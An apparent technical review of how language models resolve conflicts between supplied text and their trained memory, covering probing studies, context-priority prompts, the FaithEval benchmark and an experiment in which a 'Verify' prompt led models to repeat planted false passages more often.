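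Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, recorded four small models' answers about simple facts, then contradicted those answers with statements such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". They trained a linear classifier, a simple statistical model, to predict from a model's internal states whether it would follow the statement or its memory. The classifier was right up to 87% of the time on kinds of fact absent from its training, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, they applied the same method to the first word of the prompt, which comes before the contradiction, and it did no better than chance.

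This shows that a model's choice of source can be detected before it answers, but the model could encode that choice without keeping the other source's answer. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, also report that the conflict itself can be detected before the model answers, which suggests that the model at least encodes a disagreement between its memory and the text. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) continues this work with the aim of warning users when a model relies on memory or irrelevant text.

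*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) gives more direct evidence about the answer the model does not give. Its method marks a chosen name and tests each layer of the model for information about that name. Conflicting knowledge kept a "residual presence" across the layers, so the model did not simply erase one side. *CoRect* (2026) reports a similar result, using a technique that reads off the word each layer favours. The correct answer often ranked high in the middle layers, but another answer overtook it before the output. In one case the middle layers favoured the correct answer, "111", but the model wrote "5".

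The best evidence comes from changing the model's internal state and observing how its answer changes. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran questions with and without a false passage, such as one naming Lyon as the capital of France. They averaged the internal state in each condition and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction pushed the model towards its memory, and subtracting it pushed the model towards the text. At intermediate strengths, some replies mixed the two answers or did not settle on either.

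On one set of altered passages, the intervention raised the share of replies that gave only the parametric answer from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B, with the same passages and questions in both conditions. The direction used in the intervention is an average over many questions, so it can't carry the answer to any particular one, and the recovered answers must have come from the model. The same method raised the share in Qwen3 8B only from 46.5% to 54.6%. The unstated answer is often recoverable, but this intervention does not always recover it.

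It is less clear whether the two kinds of knowledge are separate inside the model. The NeurIPS paper finds that they pass through different attention heads, the components that move information between words. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, find that the most influential heads contribute to both. Researchers also disagree about directions. Lou and colleagues control which source the model uses with a single direction, so relying more on memory means relying less on context. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) argues for two directions, which would let both sources be strong at once. It also finds that step-by-step reasoning lies close to the context direction. If so, asking a model to reason while it can see the passage may make it rely more on that text, which is another reason to get the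 parametric answer in a separate call.

### Several answers, each with its source

The same approach extends to documents that contradict each other. In *Adaptive Question Answering*, Shaier, Kobren and Ogren (2024) asked models to report every answer in the supplied documents, with a citation for each, but did not address conflicts with memory. Their conflict-aware prompt contains worked examples with labelled documents, where the reply introduces one answer with "According to Document 1 the answer is" and then attributes a different answer to Document 2.

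One of their datasets, DisentQA-DupliCite, pairs an original DisentQA passage with its altered copy. In one item, the 28th US president is Woodrow Wilson in the original and Angela Hunte in the copy. The correct reply gives both names and cites the document for each. In *Factuality or Fiction?*, Patel and Anand (2024) later ran the test on two commercial models. The table shows how often each model gave both answers and how accurate its citations were, as scored automatically.

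| Model | Both answers, ordinary prompt | Both answers, conflict-aware prompt | Citation accuracy, conflict-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2% | 76.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.67% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.81% | 93.0% | 0% |

The zeros almost certainly reflect the marking, which requires an exact citation string. When Patel and Anand read 20 of Claude's replies by hand, they put its citation accuracy at 55%. Their other figures also need some caution, because both commercial models gave at least one correct answer 100% of the time on all three datasets and both prompts. Still, the increase in two-answer replies is large and fits the results for the older models. GPT-4o-mini could evidently report both answers, but rarely did until prompted to.

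DisentQA-DupliCite is an easy test because the two passages are almost identical, so the differing name stands out. When Shaier, Kobren and Ogren had ChatGPT paraphrase the passages, the share of replies with both answers fell from 79.0% to 58.0% for Llama 2 13B. On ambiguous questions, the share was 35.4% for Llama 2 70B. The prompt worked worst on questions that required combining several documents mixed in with irrelevant ones. No model gave even two of the three answers more than 20% of the time, and almost none of the citations were right. These models are old, but Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, still describe questions with several valid answers as a challenge.

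Shaier, Kobren and Ogren also tried giving the model one document at a time. This makes citation trivial, because each answer can be matched to the document supplied. But Llama 2 70B then produced both answers only 45.8% of the time, compared with 88.3% when it was given the documents together, along with worked examples. One likely reason is that a model given only the altered passage about the 28th president may still answer "Woodrow Wilson" from memory. Separate calls keep the text from influencing the parametric answer, but memory can still influence the contextual one. The prompt therefore still has to tell the model to use only the text, and someone should check the answer against the passage.

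Prompting a model to expect conflict can also lower its accuracy when there is none. On the original DisentQA passages, the conflict-aware prompt lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 88.1% for Llama 2 70B and, in the worst case, from 81.2% to 73.9% for MPT-7B. Fine-tuning the models to report conflicts lowered accuracy far more, from 84.8% to 64.3% for Llama 2 7B. The prompt is therefore safer than fine-tuning for a system whose documents usually agree with the model's memory.

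### What two answers cost

The separate call for a parametric answer takes little extra compute because it contains the question but not the passage. If the passage has 2,000 words and the question has 20, this call adds about 1% to the text the model reads. The two calls can also run at the same time. Querying each document separately takes one call per document, and it fails on questions that need facts from more than one document.

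Longer replies are a bigger drawback, because the user has to read two answers even when they agree. A program can hide the duplicate, but it has to treat "Pareto optimality" and "Pareto efficiency" as the same answer. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions again, only about 25% of the new answers matched the original word for word, and 65% were synonyms. A program that compared only the wording would report many false conflicts.

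Someone still has to choose between the two answers. When one source is right and the other wrong, a user who picks at random is right half the time, which is never better than always following the source that is right more often. Two answers improve accuracy only if the user knows something that helps to decide between them, such as the document's date or author. An automated system that must enter one value in a database has no user to ask, so it needs a rule for choosing.

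## Instructions to follow the supplied text

The simplest rule is that the model always follows the supplied text over its memory. A developer can add this context-priority instruction to a prompt in one sentence, such as "Answer using only the document below", with no extra training.

The case for telling a model to follow the supplied text is clearest with private documents. When an employee asks how much leave the staff handbook allows, the model did not see the handbook in training, and whatever it remembers about leave comes from other employers. Facts newer than the training data are similar, because the model has few correct memories for the text to override. With a fictional or hypothetical premise, the user knows the text is false and wants the model to reason from it anyway.

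Models don't always follow the supplied text without being told to. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT-3.5 model a passage that named Elon Musk as the owner and CEO of Twitter, then asked who the CEO was. The model answered "Jack Dorsey", which was out of date.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

The most effective wording Zhou and colleagues found presents the passage as something a person said and asks for that person's opinion. In one test item, they replaced Lady Gaga with "Bosco" in a passage about the 2017 Super Bowl. The table shows the key sentence of the passage and the question in each form.

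| Form | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The show was headlined by Bosco. | Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? |
| Recast | Bob said, "The show was headlined by Bosco." | Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? |

GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain question, to the question ending with "based on the given text", and to the prompt that opened with an instruction to read the information. It answered "Bosco" only when the question was recast.

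Zhou and colleagues explain this by analogy with people, who can answer a question of fact from memory but have to listen to a speaker to learn the speaker's opinion. A simpler explanation is that recasting the question means the model no longer has to choose between the text and the facts. "Lady Gaga" is the true answer to the plain question but a wrong answer to the recast one, because Bob said Bosco. However, if a product then drops Bob and shows the user only "Bosco", an accurate report of what he said becomes a false statement about the Super Bowl.

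The paper's second method adds worked examples with altered facts. For each test question, a program finds up to 16 similar questions whose passages also contain a false answer, and the prompt presents each false answer as correct. The table shows GPT-3.5's memorization ratio, which is lower when the model follows the text more often.

| Wording | No examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
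|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Separate instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Altered examples had a larger effect than any wording of the instruction. True examples made the model rely on memory more, probably because a model can answer many questions about well-known facts without reading the passage, so the examples don't show that the passage matters.

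The same prompts also helped models abstain. In a test of 113 news questions with search results, GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt chose "I don't know" for only 30.6% of the questions that the results did not answer. The prompt that combined Bob's opinion with an instruction raised this to 87.8%, and the model still answered every answerable question correctly. Llama 2 7B improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%.

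Zhou and colleagues tested conflicts only on items the model already knew, and every altered passage was false. With their best prompt, the share of responses containing the true answer fell from 32.1% to 2.8%, while the share adopting the false answer rose from 59.0% to 90.9%. They acknowledge that the method assumes reliable context. The recast prompt barely reduced accuracy on the original, true passages. Without examples, 90.5% of responses contained the right answer, compared with 92.1% for the plain prompt.

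These models are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but one comparison from the paper still helps to interpret other studies. Among questions that a model could answer from memory, larger models dropped their remembered answers more often than smaller ones. Across all questions, larger models repeated memorized answers more often because they had memorized more of them. The smallest model had memorized 121 of the answers and the largest 2,773. Whether larger models seem more likely to stick to memorized answers therefore depends on which questions the researcher keeps.

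### Tasks that need different sources

Most studies of context priority use questions that the model is supposed to answer from the passage. *Task Matters* keeps the conflict the same and changes the task. To find beliefs that the model holds consistently, it asks about each candidate answer in several wordings and keeps a question only if the model always accepts one answer and rejects the other. It then puts passages for and against each belief into five tasks. The table uses a question about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model remembers fishing, but the passage describes jobs in IT, medicine and trading.

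| Task | What the prompt asks for | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and other jobs |
| Context only | Use only the passage | IT, medicine, engineering, trading |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage | Fishing |
| Memory and context | Combine the passage with the model's own knowledge | Both answers |
| Two passages | Reflect both passages, one for each answer | Both answers |

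The passages also differ in plausibility. For example, a model's answer from memory might be that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradicting passage attributes the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party. Another version of the plausible passage also explains why its answer is right. In every task except extraction, the model wrote an explanation and then chose from four options.

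Conflict between the text and the model's memory had little effect on extraction, where the model only has to copy. It reduced accuracy much more in the next two tasks, as seen in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model.

| Passage | Context-only task | Memory-only task |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| Plausible contradiction | 70.2% | 25.7% |
| Plausible contradiction with explanation | 85.5% | 4.1% |
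| Implausible contradiction | 41.6% | 48.4% |

Adding an explanation to the passage raised accuracy by 15 points in the context-only task, where the model was supposed to answer from the passage, and lowered it by 22 points in the memory-only task. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version also helped in the context-only task, and did less harm than the explanation in the memory-only task. A developer who wants the model to follow a document can therefore include it twice, but repetition would also make a false document more persuasive.

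GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, had the same difficulties. On the memory-only task, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contained a plausible contradiction and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. On the context-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Hypothetical premises often look implausible, so the instruction to follow the text may be least reliable for hypothetical questions, even though they are one of the uses for which it is most clearly right.

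These scores measure whether a model follows the instruction, not whether its answer is true. The plausible contradictions come from datasets in which a question has more than one documented answer, so the remembered answer may be wrong. A model that switches to the passage's answer in the memory-only task has disobeyed the prompt, but its answer may still be correct.

Models did poorly when the right response contained both answers. On the memory-and-context task with plausible contradictions, Qwen2.5-7B selected exactly the two expected answers in 0.5% of cases. With two passages, one of them a plausible contradiction, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 59.7, below the score of about 67 that a model would get by always giving exactly one of the two right answers. The prompts allowed several answers but did not ask for one from each source, which is another reason to ask for both answers explicitly.

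More forceful wording does not reliably improve scores. Sun, Bai and Dredze tested three instructions on two small models: "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The last raised Mistral 7B's average score from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. They conclude that the wording does not change the pattern across passages. The detailed Mistral results only partly support this, because the model's context-only scores in this test were higher with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones, the reverse of the main experiment.

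Ignoring the context also causes errors when a model grades other models' answers. A grader should mark against the reference answer it receives, even when its memory contradicts that answer. One question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response agreed, but repeated its passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The mark was wrong under the grading rules, though a safety warning would have been sensible. On 50 responses, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Benchmarks that use a model as the judge may therefore undercount answers that are faithful to the supplied text but false.

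### Code that calls a removed function

Software gives a practical reason for the context to win. Libraries change after a model's training ends, and a program that calls a removed function fails however well the model remembers that function. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated! Understanding, Detecting, and Steering Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with three small Llama 3 models in four steps:

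1. The model writes a Python program to solve a problem.
2. Software lists the functions that the program uses.
3. A new prompt states that one of them "has been deprecated and removed" and sets the same problem.
4. Software checks whether the new program still contains the function. If it doesn't, a test suite checks that the program works with the function disabled.

| Model | Still used the function | Avoided it | Avoided it, and the program worked |
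|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 94.9% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 billion | 84.4% | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| 8 billion | 82.6% | 17.4% | 14.1% |

If the statement had been true, more than four in five of the largest model's programs would have called a function that no longer existed. Naming a replacement that behaved identically did not increase the number of working programs that avoided the old function. The 8-billion-parameter model switched completely to the replacement in 25.7% of cases, but only 14.1% of its programs both switched and worked, the same share that had avoided the old function and worked when no replacement was named. Another 13.8% used both functions.

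Bae and colleagues suggest that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answers about facts it has learned well. Given a one-sentence false claim, the 8-billion-parameter model adopted a wrong capital city in 0.5% of cases and a wrong Olympic champion in 77%. For Python's ordinary functions, the rate is probably closer to the one for capital cities.

The study is a weak test of explicitly instructing a model to trust the context over its memory. Its prompts stated as fact that a function had been removed, but did not include such an instruction. The claims that Python had lost a basic function were also false, so a model had some reason to reject them. That reason does not apply to the prompts that described an imaginary language like Python with one function missing, where the model should have accepted the premise. Newer and larger models may do much better, but the study does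 not include any.

### What FaithEval's counterfactual task rewards

The counterfactual task in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of context priority. It has about 1,000 questions, adapted from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question, a language model writes several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, and software checks that every word of that option appears in the text. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes the magnetic properties of wood and shipbuilders who used them. The model being tested scores a point only if it answers "Wood is magnetic" instead of "Wood is buoyant".

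The prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the scoring fairly tests whether the model follows instructions. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the false passages, it gave the required false answer 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. Ming and colleagues treat the difference as a serious lack of faithfulness.

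The 47.5% is also the rate at which the model gave the passage's false answer to questions it could nearly always answer correctly. A model with a perfect score would answer that wood is magnetic. This is harmless if it does so only because the prompt restricts it to the passage, but the score can't show that, because the standard prompt always includes the restriction. It would be useful to also test the model on the same passages with an ordinary question. A good model would then reject the false text, while a gullible one would still follow it, even though both would get the same counterfactual score on FaithEval.

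Others have adopted the FaithEval score as a general measure of quality. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and gives credit for strictly following a passage even when the passage is flawed. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of hallucination (false or unsupported statements), is more explicit that the expected answers need not be factually accurate.

Some training methods also reward following the supplied text. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains a model on pairs of responses to a false passage. The preferred response follows the passage, and the rejected one, which gives the true answer, is labelled "stubborn". The training input contains only the passage and the question, so the model may learn to follow false text without being instructed to. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) also trains models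 on passages that contradict common sense, so that they don't rely solely on what they have learned.

A test can measure attention to the text without rewarding falsehoods. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one passage that contains the information needed to answer it and another that lacks it. The model should answer when given the first passage and abstain when given the second, even if it remembers the correct answer. It never gets credit for a false answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal work, uses FaithEval's other two tasks, which test whether the model recognises that the documents lack an answer or contradict each other. Lawyers need both skills, and neither task requires the model to accept a false passage as true.

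### What the laboratories advise

The leading laboratories recommend context-priority instructions in their prompting guides. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, for a model released in 2025, offers two versions. The strict one begins "Only use the documents in the provided External Context" and gives the model a fixed sentence for declining, which it must use even if the user insists on an answer. The looser one makes the context the default but lets the model add its own basic knowledge when it is confident. This helps when a document omits common knowledge, but it doesn't cover cases where the model is confident of something the document contradicts.

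Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs are fictional. It suggests telling the model to "Treat the provided context as the absolute limit of truth" and to report that information is unavailable if the context does not state it.

The guide also warns against a bare "do not infer", which can stop the model from doing simple arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends asking for "calculations and logical deductions based strictly on the provided text". Despite this warning, the longer template for the crab problem includes an instruction not to infer anything from the supplied facts. A developer who wants the profit calculated from revenue and costs should remove that line.

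Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to tell Claude to "only use information from provided documents and not its general knowledge". It also recommends explicitly allowing the model to say that it doesn't know and, for long documents, suggests having it extract exact quotations before doing the task. The quotations let a reader check the answer against the document, but if the document is wrong, the answer will still be false even though the quotation is genuine.

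The guides differ on where the instruction should go. OpenAI found that instructions worked best when they were placed both before and after a long context. If they appeared only once, they worked better before it. Google recommends putting the most important restrictions at the end. A developer who changes models should therefore test the placement again.

### When the text should win

An instruction to follow the supplied text over the model's memory is right when the user wants to know what the text says, as in summaries, contract reviews, fiction and hypothetical premises. In these cases, it does not matter whether the text is true. The answer should still make clear that it is reporting the text, because someone may later read it as fact.

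If the user wants the truth, an instruction to follow the supplied text is better than always trusting memory only when the text is right more often than the model. Suppose a search tool returns pages that are right 70% of the time. GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 78% of Lai and Huang's older news questions from memory, so always following the page would lower its accuracy on questions like those. It correctly answered 4.6% of the questions about newer events, so the same rule would raise its accuracy there to about 70%. Lai and Huang use their own versions of the instruction, Passage-first and Context only, in a harder case, where the user wants the truth and the passage is false.

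## Why a prompt to check the text can overturn correct answers

Lai and Huang tested a prompt called Verify, which tells the model to check a passage before using it, an obvious protection against false text. On questions about news events old enough for the models to have learned about them in training, the prompt made all five models repeat false answers more often, and most of these false answers replaced correct ones. Verify also tells the model to base its answer mainly on the passage, so a further experiment tries to separate the effects of the two instructions.

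### The questions and passages

FutureBench has 3,629 questions in two groups. The 1,827 earlier questions are about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The 1,802 later questions are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the training cutoffs of all six models in the study. The sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was unavailable when Lai and Huang ran the earlier questions.

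Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length for each question. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient passage contains neither answer. Nearly all the false passages (96.8%) are fluent new accounts, which Xie and colleagues had found far more persuasive than passages with a swapped name. Software checked which answers appeared in each passage, and Gemini rewrote any passage that failed. The check doesn't distinguish true passages that state the correct answer clearly from those that only mention it.

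Each model answered the same question with the same passage under several prompts, so differences between passages can't explain a difference in answers between two prompts. The no-context probe sorted the questions into known and unknown for each model.

Gemini 3 Flash also marked the responses, and no human checked its marks. GPT-5.1 marked some of them again and agreed with Gemini on 92.0% of a sample of 200 and 99.4% of a larger set of 6,314. Errors at these rates can't explain the largest changes that Lai and Huang report, though they could matter for changes of one or two points. A more serious limit is that Gemini wrote every passage, because real hoaxes and outdated pages may be more or less convincing than the ones it wrote.

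### Which source wins, and whether the model checks

The table lists the study's ten prompts. The last column matters because some prompts let the model answer from memory when the passage doesn't help, while others require it to abstain.

| Prompt | Source that wins a conflict | Check | If the passage is inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | Memory (no passage) | No | – |
| Baseline | Memory | No | Answer from memory |
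| Context only | Passage | No | Abstain |
| Passage-first | Passage | No | Answer from memory |
| Verify | Passage | Yes | Abstain |
| Brief | Passage, if it passes the check | Yes | Answer from memory |
| CoT-Extended | The model decides | Yes | Answer from memory |
| Soft | Memory | Weigh both sources | Answer from memory |
| Adversarial-Aware | Memory | No, but a warning about misleading text | Answer from memory |
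| Knowledge-Anchor | Memory | Compare passage with memory | Answer from memory |

In every prompt that allows an answer from memory, the model may still abstain if it doesn't know the answer.

Baseline includes a warning that the passage may be incorrect and an instruction to give the answer the model believes is right. Under Verify, the model must silently check whether the passage is relevant, contains enough evidence and is consistent with itself. A well-written false passage passes all three checks. The model can also use its own knowledge to detect "obvious contradictions", but it is supposed to abstain if it finds one. A model that follows Verify therefore can't correct a false passage, even when its memory contains the right answer.

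### Events from before the end of training

The table shows the results for the earlier questions.

| Model | False-answer adoption, Baseline | False-answer adoption, Verify | Accuracy with true passages, Baseline | Accuracy with true passages, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
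| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Verify made every model worse on both measures. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, which had resisted false passages best under Baseline, lost most of that resistance. The other three had little room to get worse, since they already repeated about four in five of the planted answers.

Because each question appears under both prompts, the change comes from counting the questions on which the response switched. Let *b* be the number of questions on which a model gave the planted answer under Verify but not under Baseline, *c* the number on which it did the reverse, and *N* the number of questions with usable responses under both. The change in percentage points is:

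Δ = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*

For o4-mini, *b* was 976, *c* was 6 and *N* was 1,825, so the change was 100 × 970 / 1,825, or 53.2 points. The net change alone doesn't show that the check helped on only six questions, where o4-mini stopped repeating the planted answer. DeepSeek-V3's smaller rise of 6.9 points came from 188 switches to the planted answer and 62 away from it.

Of o4-mini's 976 new false answers, 707 were displaced answers, meaning the model had answered correctly under Baseline with the same false passage. On the other 269 questions, it had abstained or made a different error. For GPT-5.1, 552 of the 599 new false answers were displaced. Verify overturned correct answers to 39% of the earlier questions for o4-mini and 30% for GPT-5.1. For example, on the question about Joe Biden's health secretary, o4-mini was given the false passage both times and answered "Xavier Becerra" under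 Baseline but "Julian Castro" under Verify.

The rise in false-answer adoption was larger on known items than on unknown ones in all five models. It was 60.4 points on known items and 41.1 on unknown ones for o4-mini, and 37.3 and 13.9 points for GPT-5.1. In the other three models, it was 12 to 16 points on known items and 1.5 points or less on unknown ones. The increase on unknown items was small partly because these three models already repeated more than 91% of the planted answers on those items.

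### Abstaining when the passage is true

When the prompt changed from Baseline to Verify, GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. Of the 550 correct answers it lost, 536 became abstentions. For o4-mini, 398 of the 425 lost correct answers became abstentions.

A model could fail in opposite ways on the same question. o4-mini was asked which caucus the US politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under Baseline, it correctly answered "America First Caucus" with either passage. Under Verify, it abstained when the passage was true and answered "Freedom First Caucus" when the passage was false. This happened on 195 of the 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly under Baseline with both passages, and on 186 of 958 for GPT-5.1.

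The check rejected true passages and accepted false ones about the same event, possibly because some of the true passages do not state the answer clearly enough. Under Baseline, the model can fill the gap from memory, but under Verify it must abstain. Results on the later events give this explanation some support. The models had almost no memory of those events, and GPT-5.1, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini were right 78% to 84% of the time under Verify with true passages, compared with 62% to 66% on the earlier events. The earlier passages may therefore have been less clear. If so, many of the abstentions followed the prompt correctly, and the fault lies in forbidding the model to answer from memory, which still leaves the user without the answer.

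### Events from after the end of training

On the later events, false-answer adoption rose in only one of the six models.

| Model | False-answer adoption, Baseline | False-answer adoption, Verify | Accuracy with true passages, Baseline | Accuracy with true passages, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
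| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Without a passage, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of these questions correctly, so Verify had few correct answers to overturn. The models also had little knowledge to help them recognise a false passage. GPT-5.1 had repeated 42.7% of the planted answers about earlier events under Baseline, but it repeated 92.0% of those about later events.

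Where Verify lowered false-answer adoption, it did so by making the model abstain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions. It abstained on 243 of them and answered the other four correctly. It also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly under Baseline with a true passage.

In all six models, the check lowered accuracy with true passages by more than it lowered the rate at which the models repeated planted false answers. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, repeated planted answers 12.0 points less often, but its accuracy with true passages fell by 19.5 points. On these events, then, the check made some models more reluctant to answer without making them better at telling true passages from false ones. This can still be worthwhile if a false answer does much more harm than no answer, or if false passages are common. If most passages are true, the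 main effect is that the user gets fewer correct answers.

A few of the later questions ask about facts that a model could have learned earlier. On one of these, o4-mini correctly said, both from memory and under Baseline, that Microsoft would end support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. Under Verify, it gave the passage's date of October 10, 2028. It also changed its answer about Justin Fairfax's former office in Virginia from lieutenant governor to attorney general.

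### Separating the check from the priority

Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 of the later questions to find out whether the check or the priority given to the passage was responsible. Passage-first gives the passage priority but includes no check. Soft instructs the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge and prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table shows how often false answers were adopted under each prompt.

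| Prompt | o4-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Passage-first | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Verify | 95.6% | 79.2% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Soft | 69.0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

In every model, false-answer adoption rose from Baseline to Passage-first and fell from Passage-first to Verify. Prioritizing the context therefore does harm by itself, and adding a check reduces that harm somewhat. Verify is worse than Baseline only if the rise was larger than the fall.

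For Llama 4 Maverick, context priority added 6.0 points, but moving to Verify subtracted 17.5, leaving it 11.5 points below Baseline. For o4-mini, context priority added 15.1 points and moving to Verify subtracted only 1.8, leaving it 13.3 points above Baseline. Llama had less to gain from context priority because it already repeated 90.7% of the planted answers under Baseline, while o4-mini resisted more of them. Under Verify, Llama often abstained, whether the passage was true or false. o4-mini accepted nearly every passage, so in practice it followed only the instruction to put the passage first.

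The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the check. If the passage is inadequate, Passage-first tells the model to answer from memory, while Verify tells it to abstain. Verify also mentions using the model's own knowledge to detect contradictions. The fall from Passage-first to Verify could come from any of these differences or from the wording. The four prompts were also tested only on later events, which the models remembered little about, so the comparison does not show how much of o4-mini's 53-point rise on earlier events came from context priority.

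Two other checking prompts, Brief and CoT-Extended, let the model answer from memory if it judges the passage unreliable. CoT-Extended also explicitly asks it to choose between the two sources. On the same 902 questions, o4-mini's false-answer adoption was 89.5% with Brief and 93.0% with CoT-Extended, lower than with Verify but higher than the 82.3% under Baseline. Asking o4-mini to judge a passage first seems to make it more likely to repeat what the passage says, even when the prompt does not give the passage outright priority. The model may give more weight to a passage that has passed a check, though the experiment can't show this.

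### What a check can catch

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) found the same weakness in prompts that ask whether the text is good enough to answer from. Setiawan told three small open models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one of the five passages supported a false answer, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name from that passage and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient changed little, because a false passage can contain everything needed to answer.

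Setiawan also tried comparing the model's answer from the passages with its answer from a separate call without them. The system abstained if the model was confident of a different answer in the separate call. This lowered the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, because the system abstained even when the passage was right and the model's confident answer from memory was wrong.

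Abstention also loses correct answers in another common case, where the text is true but answers a different question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models such text, for example a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015. On questions that the models could answer without text, this led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. An instruction to use only text that applies to the question, and otherwise to abstain, lowered that to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained on 77.9% of the questions. When the text contained the right answer, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. As with Verify, much of this loss occurs because the instruction does not let the model answer from memory.

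A model can also recognise a problem with the text when asked about it separately, but still follow the text when answering. In the same study, the models correctly judged 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts not to apply to the question. When they had judged correctly and could answer the question unaided, they still gave the text's answer 20.3% of the time. The judgement and the answer came from separate requests, so the models may not have made the same judgement while answering.

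Lai and Huang retested o4-mini on 31 later questions that it had answered correctly from memory and under Baseline but incorrectly under Verify. They told it to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It gave the false answer on 27 of the 31. Its responses did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict, and some of the longer ones argued for the false claim. These cases are not typical, because the researchers chose questions on which o4-mini had already failed. Still, they show that asking a model to compare its memory with the passage is not enough to reveal a conflict. The passage was in the prompt when o4-mini stated what it knew, so it could leak into that statement, as it can when a model gives both answers in a single call. The test does not show how often other models tell the user about a conflict.

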